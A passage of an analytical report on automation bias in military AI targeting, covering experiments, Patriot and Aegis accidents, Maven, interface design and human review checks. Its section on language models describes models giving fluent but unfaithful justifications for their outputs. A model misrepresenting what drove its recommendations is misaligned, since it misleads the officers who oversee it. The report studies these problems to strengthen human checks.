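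Horowitz and Kahn also gave each person a score for their background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent at moderate scores and fell to 16 percent at the highest. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a brief introduction to AI could increase their trust in it without improving their judgment.

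However, the evidence for that conclusion is thin. Participants correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely better than tossing a coin. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, so changing an answer doesn't necessarily show too much trust. Only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so very few people were at the top of the scale. The study also did not randomly assign people to learn about AI, so those with high scores may differ in other ways.

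Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. The researchers estimated rates of 8.3 and 18.2 percent for trials in which the AI was wrong, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it.

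This is the best available evidence that military users may resist bad advice better than civilians do, and the researchers describe it as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The reason the cadets did better is less clear. They had correctly identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft, compared with 52 percent for the civilians, so they had better reason to trust their own judgment. The statistical model adjusts for this difference, but the difference is large. Background in AI did not predict errors once the model accounted for group, which suggests that AI lessons were not the reason. The civilians also took the survey three years before the cadets did. The researchers say they cannot prove that training was the cause.

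The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin see this as a sign of well-judged trust. It could also be a weakness, because in this experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. Officers who respond strongly to such a description rely on the honesty of whoever gives it.

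Both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That would be a serious problem, but the figure may be inflated. The researchers say they kept only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44 percent of them, which would give about 519 trials before any exclusions, and the paper counts 516. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would be counted as rejecting correct advice.

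The experiment could not test whether people miss what the machine fails to flag. The cadets were also not serving operators, and they judged pictures in a short online survey. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin recommend repeating the study with non-commissioned officers and mid- or late-career officers. The US Air Force's DASH experiments did use serving personnel, but their published results do not show how often operators accepted a bad recommendation.

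### Patriot and Aegis

Evidence from real operations comes mainly from air defence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the US Army's Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis, a similar system on warships. Both can track and identify aircraft and missiles, rank the threats, and fire automatically unless a human intervenes. The two services taught their crews to use these functions very differently.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Critics later said the Army's air-defence training relied on "rote drills" instead of developing judgement. Patriot's good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In one, friendly forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site. In the other two, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US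 Navy jet, killing three people. In some of the incidents, a human had confirmed the wrong target and the system was not firing automatically.

The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft could be faulty. But in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a military aircraft descending towards them.

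Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that an organisation can build automation bias into its routines, and that teaching people to be sceptical has its own dangers. The Patriot case supports the first point well, because guidance, drills and past success all pushed crews towards accepting the machine's identification. The study is weak as a comparison of training methods, though, because it covers a handful of disasters and does not count how often each service's crews correctly overruled their system. The conditions also differed, since Patriot batteries in Iraq were operating with many friendly aircraft overhead.

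Other accounts of the same accidents put less weight on the crews. According to Breaking Defense, much of Patriot's software came from an earlier programme to stop nuclear missiles, in which almost everything on the radar would have been hostile. The software remained biased towards shooting when the Army used it among friendly aircraft. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* adds that the Tornado's transponder failed to identify it as friendly and that the Patriot crew lacked equipment that might have prevented the accident. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot and Vincennes cases to support a theory that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents.

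If these explanations are right, better training might have helped. Breaking Defense reports that neither Army leaders nor Patriot operators understood that the software was biased towards shooting. A crew that knew this, and knew how rare enemy missiles were, would have had good reason to doubt an alert. But the Tornado's transponder would still have been faulty, and the crew would have had no more time.

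The lessons apply only partly to newer AI. Patriot and Aegis identify objects using rules about speed, location and electronic signals, and an instructor can explain each rule. A detector trained on images has no such list of rules, so its operators have to study examples to learn where it tends to fail.

### What NATO and US staffs learn now

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, directs the alliance's largest exercises. In August 2025, more than 100 people attended a course there on the NATO version of Maven, according to the centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025). The course had one version for general users and another for developers. Staff from Palantir, which built the software, helped participants prepare scenarios for the exercise Steadfast Duel.

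NATO's Joint Warfare Centre held another Maven demonstration in January 2026. That month it also took over responsibility for introducing AI into NATO training, according to its *Joint Warfare Centre Advances AI in NATO Training and Exercises* (2026). It plans to use the software to write the lists of incidents that drive an exercise. The Centre's work matters beyond Stavanger because joint exercises are one way practices pass between allies.

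In its accounts of both events, the Centre emphasises speed, efficiency and better use of data. It mentions no lessons on error rates or practice at rejecting wrong outputs. The instructors may have covered these subjects, and many participants were there to learn how to build exercises, not to choose targets. Still, nothing published about the courses shows that they prepare people for Maven's errors. The Centre is well placed to add this training. If software writes the incident list for an exercise, the organisers could have it include false detections and missed targets, and record how many the staff catch.

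The US Army's Command and General Staff College, which teaches mid-career officers, has gone further in its stated aims. In November 2025 it held a wargame in which students planned with the help of AI. *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (Delaporte, 2026) quotes an article about the wargame that called for AI to become the default in all the college's planning exercises from the 2026–27 academic year. The article also called for every field officer to learn to check AI results quickly, override them and detect hallucinations.

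According to that article, AI helped the students complete more work and helped novice planners apply doctrine more deeply. Delaporte gives no figures for how many AI errors the students noticed. She sees great value in letting students explore more courses of action, but warns that less experienced users may come to depend on the software. If novices benefit most from the software, they may also be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

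### Whether training cures automation bias

Nobody has shown that lessons on AI help people catch its errors. The West Point result is encouraging, but the difference between cadets and civilians could just as easily come from selection, motivation or skill at recognising aircraft. A convincing trial would assign serving analysts to a course at random, insert wrong outputs into their normal work, and repeat the test some months later, because the effect of a warning may fade.

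Knowing about automation bias is probably also not enough to prevent it. In 2016 Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's Autopilot and wrote that he had missed motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls, which he added was "not a recommended use". He understood the rule and still broke it, because the system worked well enough to let his attention wander. An analyst who scores full marks in an examination on automation bias could also stop paying attention during a long shift.

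Some critics think the emphasis on operators is misplaced. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group ARI, argues that unreliable and opaque systems are design problems and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. It calls for certification before the government awards a contract. The argument is strong where the operator lacks information or time. Training cannot help an analyst see a detail that the screen does not show, but displays that explain an output may help.

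A well-designed system can still fail if its operators are untrained. Patriot's semi-automatic mode let crews refuse an engagement, but they still confirmed wrong targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also point out that if an organisation's procedures direct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, even if every operator follows the rules. Training should therefore be a condition for using an AI decision-support system, but a commander should not accept a higher error rate from the software just because the operators have passed a course.

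A course that consists only of warnings could cause the opposite error, with analysts rejecting correct marks and letting enemy guns go on firing. The Vincennes crew had accurate information in front of them and acted against it. The AutoPractices toolkit aims for trust that matches performance, so instructors need to show trainees the system's successes as well as its failures, in roughly the proportions they will meet.

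### Losing the ability to work without the system

People who regularly use good software get worse at the work it does for them. Training can reduce this loss of skill but probably not remove it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita discuss Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots then put the aircraft into a stall, a situation that automation had made rare, and did not recover. Numerous confusing alerts contributed to the crash, but the crash also raised concern that pilots were losing skills they seldom had to use.

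An image analyst could lose skill in the same way. After a year of confirming or rejecting the software's marks, the analyst has had little practice at searching unmarked images. Newer analysts may never have learned to do it. This would weaken the fallback, and it would also weaken everyday checks, because an analyst who can no longer recognise a camouflaged howitzer will not notice that the detector has missed one.

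In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's staff college, worry about a different skill, Aristotle's practical wisdom. This is the ability to judge what is right in particular circumstances, and people develop it by repeatedly making such judgements. Ringquist and Thompson argue that commanders who keep deferring to AI may lose this ability even if the software makes their decisions more accurate. They want training with AI to include training against relying on it too much, but they also accept that a commander who routinely ignores a useful tool lacks prudence.

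Their argument is philosophical, and they do not measure any decline in judgement. Judgement may plausibly fade without use, as other skills do, but some commanders might gain practice if software takes over routine work and leaves them more time for difficult choices. A staff college could test this by giving students the same problems with and without AI at the start and end of a course.

The AutoPractices toolkit recommends continuous practice in cross-checking and critically assessing outputs, partly to prevent loss of skill. The corps could apply this by having analysts search a sample of images by eye each week before they see the detector's marks. This would maintain their skills and provide an up-to-date count of what the detector misses. New analysts could learn to search unaided before qualifying on the software. Whole-staff rehearsals without the system would be less frequent because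 they take up the time of more people.

This training takes up some of the hours that the software saves, and a commander under pressure will want to cancel it. The sessions are easiest to defend if the unit keeps a record of the results. If analysts who found 80 of 100 howitzers by eye in January find only 60 in June, the commander can see how well the fallback now works and decide whether to restore it or plan for fewer targets.

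## Designing interfaces that let people understand machine outputs

Even a well-trained analyst can judge a target nomination only by what is on the screen. If the corps's software shows just a yellow box, the words "towed howitzer" and a button marked "send", the analyst has little basis for approving or rejecting the nomination. Designers can add the evidence behind it, but anything they add can also mislead the analyst.

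### One nomination on the screen

Suppose that at 14:20 the detector marks an object at the edge of a wood on the far bank. The analyst opens the nomination, which could show six kinds of information.

| On the screen | What it helps the analyst judge | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Data points: a close-up image, with the barrel and wheel tracks outlined | Whether the object looks like a howitzer to a person | The close-up leaves out the farmyard next to it |
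| Age and source: a satellite image from 11:40 and a drone report from 13:10 | Whether the object may have moved, and whether the reports are independent | The time shown may be when the software processed the image, or both reports may go back to one image |
| Confidence value: 80% | How much checking the nomination needs | The value may come from tests in another place |
| Contrary evidence: no heat in the infrared image | Whether there is a reason to wait | An empty panel may mean that nobody looked |
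| Alternatives: lorry 15%, decoy 5% | What else the object could be | The list contains only the kinds of object that the detector has learned |
| Warning: snow, outside tested conditions | Whether the test results still apply | Analysts may take the absence of a warning as approval |

The age of the data deserves more space on the display than it usually seems to need. In this example, 80 percent is the chance that the object was a howitzer when the satellite passed at 11:40. If half of the enemy's howitzers move within two hours and forty minutes, the chance that one is still there falls to about 40 percent. An analyst who sees the percentage in large type and the time in small type could easily miss this.

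The panel shows contrary evidence only if engineers have programmed the software to look for it. It therefore needs to distinguish "infrared checked, no heat found", which is a reason to suspect a decoy, from "infrared not checked", which is a reason to request another image.

Some warnings are easy to build, because software can compare the date, place, weather and version number with the terms of the commander's authorisation. Warning about a new kind of decoy is harder, because the software has to estimate how much an image differs from the training images, and that estimate can also be wrong. *Responsible (use of) AI* (Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues, 2023), a position paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, recommends two measures that would help. One is the model card, a document describing a trained model's strengths, limits and possible biases. The other is run-time assurance,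 in which separate software monitors a model's inputs or outputs and changes them when necessary. In the corps, for example, such a monitor could disable the "send" button when it snows.

### Calibrated confidence

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often outputs with that score are correct, or P(correct | score = p) = p for every p. About 80 percent of the outputs scored at 80 percent should be right. A single output can't show whether the scores are calibrated, because even a calibrated detector should get about one in five of these wrong. Testers have to collect many outputs with similar scores and count how many are correct. If a detector labels 200 objects as howitzers, each with a score of 80 percent, about 160 should be howitzers, give or take 11. If only 120 are, the detector is overconfident.

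A confidence score can lose its calibration when the software is used somewhere new, even if the code is unchanged. In the earlier example, 84 percent of marks were correct on an exercise area, but only 32 percent were correct on a front where howitzers were rarer. If the supplier calibrated the score on the exercise area, the screen at the front could show 84 percent for marks that are right only 32 percent of the time. The corps can correct this by checking a sample of local marks and recalibrating the score.

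A useful score has to be calibrated and also separate correct marks from false ones. A detector that gave every mark on that front a score of 32 percent would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help the analyst decide which marks to check first.

A bad score can be worse than none because people use it to decide what to check. Suppose the staff has 100 marks, 40 of them false, and time to check 50. They start with the lowest scores, and a check always reveals whether a mark is false.

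| What the screen shows | False marks caught | False marks missed |
|---|---|---|
| No score, so the staff checks 50 marks at random | about 20 | about 20 |
| A calibrated score: 5 of the 50 marks at "90%" are false, and 35 of the 50 at "30%" | 35 | 5 |
| A bad score, because decoys look very like howitzers: 30 of the 50 marks at "90%" are false, and 10 of the 50 at "30%" | 10 | 30 |

The bad score sends the staff to the wrong half of the list. A milder fault, such as scores that are all ten points too high, would leave the order intact. It would still do harm if the headquarters had a rule that marks above 80 percent need no second source, because more false marks would score above that threshold.

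Such cut-offs may already matter in war. Israel has used a system called Lavender in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants. Citing a 2024 newspaper investigation, Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, it mattered a great deal whether those levels were calibrated.

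### Experiments on reasons and confidence

An experiment with uncrewed vehicles resembles the analyst's situation. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 undergraduates to choose between two vehicles for each of 200 missions. They consulted Australian Defence on the displays. Participants had up to 25 seconds to choose, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle, and adjusting for conditions such as rain. A decision aid recommended one vehicle as Plan A and offered the other as Plan B. Its recommendation was right in 75 percent of missions.

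For half the missions, the screen showed only how much weight the aid gave each factor. For the other half, it also showed which vehicle the aid preferred on each factor and how the aid calculated the scores. Sixty-seven of the participants also saw a label describing the aid as "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
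| Weights only | 86% | 72% |
| Weights and reasoning | 91% | 73% |
| Labelled "somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% |
| Labelled "highly confident" | 91% | 64% |

Showing the aid's reasoning helped people accept good advice but not reject bad advice. Participants followed more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations in both conditions. The fuller display contained enough information to find the mistakes. For example, if the aid had left out rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the chart. Participants decided about a second faster with this display and trusted the aid more, so some may have been reassured by the chart without checking it.

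The fuller display still raised the share of correct choices by about four percentage points, to roughly 86 percent. When the screen showed only the weights, people did about as well as they had in 20 practice missions without any aid, although they had less experience during the practice.

The result for confidence labels is more discouraging, because these labels were perfectly calibrated. The aid was right in 60 percent of cases marked "somewhat confident" and 90 percent of those marked "highly confident", and participants knew these figures. Yet people who saw the labels did no better overall than people who did not. They accepted more of the aid's advice, right or wrong, when the label was high and less when it was low. If calibrated labels bring no net gain, there is little benefit to offset the harm from misleading ones.

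A headquarters might get different results, because the participants were students, Plan B was always right when Plan A was wrong, and the software showed them after every mission whether they had chosen correctly. An analyst at a headquarters may wait days to learn what an object was, and rejecting one nomination does not reveal the right target.

Tatasciore and colleagues summarise other studies, which have produced mixed results. Bhaskara and colleagues found that a more detailed display made people worse at rejecting wrong advice and at telling good advice from bad. In an experiment on icing in flight, McGuirl and Sarter showed pilots how confident the aid was in each case. These pilots were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability, but many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was right. Bartlett and McCarley tried confidence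 scores in several formats on a simple visual task, and none helped.

People's beliefs about an aid's reliability also matter. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a similar vehicle task in which an aid of low or high reliability explained its advice in medium or high detail. According to the summary by Tatasciore and colleagues, more detail helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable aid but not from the more reliable one. They suggest that people who trust an aid may not examine its reasons closely. Explanations may therefore help officers least when they use software they have learned to trust.

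An analyst who receives a nomination has to respond to a proposal from the automation, but much of this research concerns other kinds of work. In a systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, only six of the studies, or 35 percent, asked participants to respond to the automation's proposals.

The clearest test of poor calibration is a civilian study, *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), in which 126 people identified cities from photographs, with three possible answers for each. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence as a percentage, then made a final choice. The AI was right 70 percent of the time for every group, but its average stated confidence was 60, 70 or 80 percent, depending on the group.

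Overstating the AI's confidence by ten points was enough to do harm. The researchers' measure of accepting wrong advice rose from 28 percent in the calibrated group to 41 percent in the overconfident one. Underconfidence instead led people to reject more of the correct advice. The AI improved participants' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its confidence score was calibrated, 7.2 when it was overconfident and 6.5 when it was underconfident. Only 26 percent of the people with the overconfident AI noticed the problem.

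In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues disclosed the miscalibration and gave feedback on each answer during practice. About three quarters now recognised the overconfidence, and they accepted less wrong advice. But they also rejected more correct advice, and their final results were no better. Telling officers that a score is too high is therefore a poor substitute for correcting it. Every group in both experiments saw a score, so the results show only that a miscalibrated score is worse than a well-calibrated one. The claim that a miscalibrated score can be worse than no score rests on the arithmetic above, and an army could easily test it by hiding the score from some of its analysts.

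### Choices that designers dispute

Designers disagree about how many courses of action to show. If the software offers only one, the commander can approve it or send it back, and sending it back takes time that the staff may not have. Several options allow a comparison, but they may all rest on the same false assumption, such as that a bridge can carry tanks. Three variants of one plan give the commander little to choose between, so the staff could require options that differ in a stated way, such as in their timing or the weapons they use. The screen also needs a way to add an option that the software omitted, especially waiting.

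When software produces hundreds of plans, as some tools did in the US Air Force's DASH experiments, it has to rank them. But a tired officer may be tempted to take the top entry without seeing the judgement behind the ranking. If the software ranks by speed, a plan that takes an hour longer but endangers fewer civilians may rank ninth. One compromise is to use the ranking to select the best three or four plans, then show those in random order with their time, losses and risk to civilians side by side. Testers could vary the order to check whether it affects officers' choices, which should depend on the plans themselves.

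There is also a case for having analysts record their own judgement before they see the machine's. An analyst who has already seen "howitzer, 80%" cannot judge the image independently, so their agreement with the software adds little evidence. The West Point study and the city experiment both used this order, but neither compared it with the reverse, so they do not show that it helps. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs against automation bias get people to engage critically with outputs and verify them independently. Recording a first answer would serve that purpose, but it takes time, and some analysts may defend a wrong answer out of pride. A headquarters could require it for targets near civilians and for a random sample of the rest.

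In the vehicle experiment, the fuller display lowered participants' reported workload, probably because the charts spared them mental calculations. Having to absorb twenty pages of text, as participants in DASH 3 did, increases workload. Romeo and Conti's review also found that explanations can encourage misplaced trust when they are simplistic or too demanding, particularly among people who know little about AI. A sensible screen might show the image, its age and the strongest contrary evidence immediately, and keep the rest one click away.

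All of these choices involve priming or nudging. In priming, what people see first affects how they interpret what follows. A red icon labelled "enemy howitzer" may lead an analyst to see a barrel in a shadow, whereas a grey outline labelled "object 14" would not suggest what the object is. A nudge arranges options to steer people towards one but leaves them free to choose another, as when the "send" button is large and green and "hold" is in a menu. In the vehicle experiment, the aid's choice was always called Plan A and appeared on the left of the charts. This may have made people more likely to accept its advice, but the experiment had no version without this labelling and placement.

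Any screen layout influences the analyst, since something has to come first. Designers can nudge analysts towards caution, for example by activating the "send" button only after the analyst has opened the contrary evidence. This adds a few seconds to every nomination, including the correct ones, and analysts may soon learn to open the panel without reading it. Designers can also remove an existing push towards approval by making "send" and "hold" the same size and colour, which has neither drawback.

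### Fluent reasons from language models

Suppose the corps adds a language model that writes a justification for each nomination, such as "Fresh wheel tracks lead to the object, and its position would allow it to cover the crossing." An officer would find this sensible. But the model may have recommended the object because it appeared on yesterday's target list, and then given the tracks as a reason, though the image may not contain any.

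Researchers distinguish between a plausible explanation, which convinces the reader, and a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a fluent, persuasive explanation can still fail to capture the computations that influenced the answer. Even a true statement about the tracks would be unfaithful if the tracks played no part in the recommendation. The officer therefore has to ask both whether the stated facts are true and whether they influenced the recommendation.

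Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do not remove the problem. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites studies in which the written steps left out factors that had affected the final answer, and others in which models trained to write irrelevant steps still answered accurately. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark of 7,186 test cases across seven kinds of task, was built in response to growing evidence that such models frequently give plausible but unfaithful explanations. Because the written steps resemble a staff officer's working, people can trust them more than they should.

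*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) accepts that a fluent rationale can summarise a pattern or suggest a hypothesis, but argues that it does not identify what produced a decision. An analyst could reasonably treat the sentence about wheel tracks as a suggestion to look for tracks, but the nomination should not give that sentence as its reason.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested how such explanations affect people's reliance on AI answers. In the main experiment, 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI system, which was wrong on half of them. The researchers varied whether its answers came with an explanation and with links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the system gave sources or when its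 explanation contradicted itself.

The same researchers had first watched 16 people use ChatGPT on three questions each. In the 13 cases where its first answer was wrong, participants agreed with it nine times and were about as confident as when it was right. Participants then tried again with follow-up prompts, such as asking the model to explain step by step. They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in only eight. The numbers are small, but they suggest that asking the model to justify itself again would not much help an officer who doubts a nomination.

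Checking sources helped more. On 11 occasions participants answered correctly despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT, and on seven of those they had checked sources. On the corps's screen, every factual statement in a generated justification should therefore link to the image or report it came from, and the software should remove any statement without a link. This would keep invented tracks out of the justification, but it could still cite real tracks that had no influence on the output.

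Testers can check whether a model's explanation is faithful by changing the evidence it cites. If the model cites tracks as its reason for recommending an object, they remove the tracks from the input and run the model again. If it still recommends the object, the tracks probably did not decide the recommendation. If it no longer does, the tracks mattered, but other factors may have mattered too. Researchers have several such methods, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models, so nobody can yet certify a model's explanations as faithful in general.

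### Testing the screen with its users

A detector can pass every accuracy test and still have a screen that analysts misread. Its engineers are poor judges of whether the screen is clear, because they already know what the numbers mean. Analysts and lawyers can comment on paper mock-ups before anyone writes the software, when moving a time stamp takes almost no work. They will also know things the engineers do not, for example that the night shift uses a smaller monitor.

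For the formal tests, armed forces can start from *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The paper draws on a NATO research group that spent four years on human control of AI and drafted model requirements for new systems. One is that a system must give a trained person the information needed for a "sufficiently accurate" understanding of its state. Others concern understanding the situation, having enough time to decide and predicting what the system will do. "Sufficiently accurate" appears in square brackets, and each project has to replace it with something measurable.

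Filling in the brackets is the difficult part, and the paper reports no experiment that would help. NATO's summary of the symposium where the paper appeared also called for robust measures of human control and more research on how people interact with AI. For the corps, the requirement might be that, after 60 seconds with a nomination, nine in ten qualified analysts can state the age of the image, identify which sources are independent, and predict whether the detector would still mark the object if a net covered the barrel. Making that prediction shows that an analyst has learned something about how the detector behaves, which repeating the detector's explanation may not show.

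Boardman and McNeish expect acceptance tests to include users in live or simulated settings. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a medical experiment, offers a useful design. Participants handled 12 emergency cases: three without AI support, three in which the AI only organised the information, and six in which it also made recommendations. The researchers deliberately made three of the 12 recommendations in those six cases wrong, choosing borderline decisions so the errors would look realistic. The corps could do the same with nominations, and also test the screen with and without a confidence score.

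Such a test has to be large enough. If ten analysts each see ten wrong nominations and reject 73 of the 100, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so a five-point advantage for one layout could easily be chance. The margin is wider if some analysts are much better than others. The corps should also report acceptance of right nominations separately from rejection of wrong ones. In the vehicle experiment, an overall accuracy figure would have shown an improvement even though people caught no more of the aid's mistakes.

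Analysts' opinions of the screen are useful for finding irritations, but the corps should not rely on those opinions alone to decide which version to buy. Participants in the vehicle experiment rated the fuller display as easier to use and more trustworthy, but still accepted 27 percent of its wrong advice.

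## Checking machine outputs before a commander acts

Analysts will approve some wrong nominations even when the screen is clear, so a headquarters needs further safeguards before anyone fires. The AutoPractices Project recommends several checks for use during operations. Staff can compare an output with other intelligence, have more than one operator review it, or slow, override or deactivate the system. A headquarters can also require a reason for each approval, set a minimum review time and cap the number of nominations a reviewer handles per shift.

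### How each check works

Comparing an output with an independent source can catch the widest range of errors. If the detector has marked a howitzer in a satellite image, the corps could send a drone to look again, or check whether a radar that tracks shells in flight has traced any back to that location. Neither source depends on the detector or the original image, so errors in those won't carry over. But this is the slowest check, and on a busy day there may be no drone to send.

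It is easier to require a second analyst to review and approve the same nomination before it goes to the commander. This catches slips, such as a tired colleague pressing the wrong button. It works best if the second analyst can't see the first one's answer, because agreeing with a colleague takes less effort than examining the image.

When the headquarters requires a reason for each approval, the analyst has to write down the evidence, such as "barrel visible in drone video, 13:10". To write that honestly, the analyst has to watch the video. The check loses its value if analysts paste the same sentence into every form or software writes it for them. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Anthropic's language model Claude drafts legal justifications for strikes inside Maven. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's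 Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a similar account from the Guardian. Officers who receive such a draft could write their own grounds before reading it.

A minimum review time keeps the "send" button inactive for, say, 60 seconds. This doesn't ensure a proper review, since an analyst can open three nominations at once without examining any of them properly. The rule also needs an exception for enemy guns that are already shelling friendly troops.

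When a reviewer reaches the cap for a shift, the staff has to find another reviewer, drop the least important nominations or ask the commander to raise the limit. Without a cap, reviewers who are short of time approve nominations faster and faster, although nobody has decided that they should, and the change may go unnoticed.

An analyst can reject a single output. If several outputs in an hour look wrong, the shift leader can slow the flow by raising the detector's threshold or requiring a second source for every output. If the errors continue, the commander can switch the system off. The AutoPractices toolkit calls a deliberate reduction in tempo "tactical patience". These steps depend on somebody noticing a pattern. Probasco reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. In combat,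 a corps would have to slow down or do without the algorithm until the improved version arrived.

### Two reviewers who see the same output

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 of every 100 wrong nominations. If their mistakes were independent, meaning that a miss by one did not change the chance of a miss by the other, only 4 of the 100 would get past both.

Reviewers who look at the same screen are not independent. Suppose 15 of the 100 wrong nominations show no sign of the error on the screen, because the image is old or the database is wrong about what a building is for. Both reviewers will miss all 15. Each also misses 5 of the other 85 through carelessness, but they rarely miss the same ones. Together they let through about 15 wrong nominations, compared with 20 for a single reviewer. A third or fourth reviewer would barely lower that number, because the evidence needed to catch the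 remaining errors isn't on the screen.

A second review is more useful if the second person has different evidence. One analyst could examine the satellite image while another sees only the drone video and intercepted signals, and neither would learn the other's conclusion until both had answered. The same applies to software, because two detectors trained on the same images will tend to mistake the same lorries for howitzers.

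### The time that 300 nominations take

Suppose the corps receives 300 nominations a day. Reviewing them all once takes 15 hours at three minutes each, or 100 minutes at 20 seconds each. The table assumes that one person can concentrate on reviewing for six hours a day and that a second review needs a different person.

| Time per nomination | One review of all 300 | Two reviews of all 300 | People needed for two reviews |
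|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 15 hours | 30 hours | 5 |
| 1 minute | 5 hours | 10 hours | 2 |
| 20 seconds | 1 hour 40 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | 2 |

In 20 seconds an analyst can read the label and glance at the image, but can't compare it with another source. A headquarters with too few reviewers will drift towards reviews this short unless it caps the number of outputs per reviewer or sets a minimum review time.

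Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the 2026 war, or about 340 a day. Reviewing each target once for three minutes would take 17 hours a day, not counting any nominations the staff rejected. These figures show the size of the task but not how long anyone spent on it, because Central Command is a large headquarters and could have reviewed many targets before the war.

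Staff can save time by reviewing some nominations more closely than others. Suppose 60 of the 300 are near civilians. If two reviewers each spend five minutes on each of those, and one reviewer spends a minute on each of the other 240, the reviews take 14 hours in total, an hour less than giving every nomination a single three-minute review. Sorting is the weak point. If a database lists a school as a barracks, the school will get only a one-minute review. Sorting by the age of the evidence as well would help, because staff can see that an image is seven years old even if they don't know what has changed since.

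### The 18th Airborne Corps and Maven

Probasco's comparison of a 20-person targeting cell with one of more than 2,000 is the best-known evidence that AI can replace staff time. She and her team attended one exercise, and they do not name the people they interviewed between June 2023 and February 2024. The corps developed Maven in exercises that began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets, where choosing the wrong target does not kill a civilian. Its commander, General Michael Kurilla, judged the project by the efficiency of targeting. Probasco sees this criterion as a strength because it left developers free to change direction, but efficiency is limited evidence of how well the staff caught errors.

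Kurilla later led Central Command and introduced elements of Maven there, according to C4ISRNET. Its 2024 article also reports that the corps could by then hand over a target through the system, a step called a "target pass", in under a minute. The figure does not show how much of that time a person spent checking the target.

Published accuracy figures suggest that checking matters. According to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times and first reported by Bloomberg in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time overall, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are old. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, says that by all accounts Maven has improved dramatically since the 2023–24 exercises, but it gives no newer accuracy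 figure.

### Press accounts of Israeli systems in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, the system for searching databases of suspected combatants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described its use early in the war. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each person it had marked, mainly confirming that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. This check would miss almost every mistaken identity, because a man wrongly marked as a militant would pass it.

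The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also doubt that operators had only seconds to decide. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without records of how long reviews took and how many nominations reviewers rejected. The accounts could also describe different things, because the rule requiring independent examination does not show how officers applied it during weeks of heavy bombing.

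### The 2026 war with Iran

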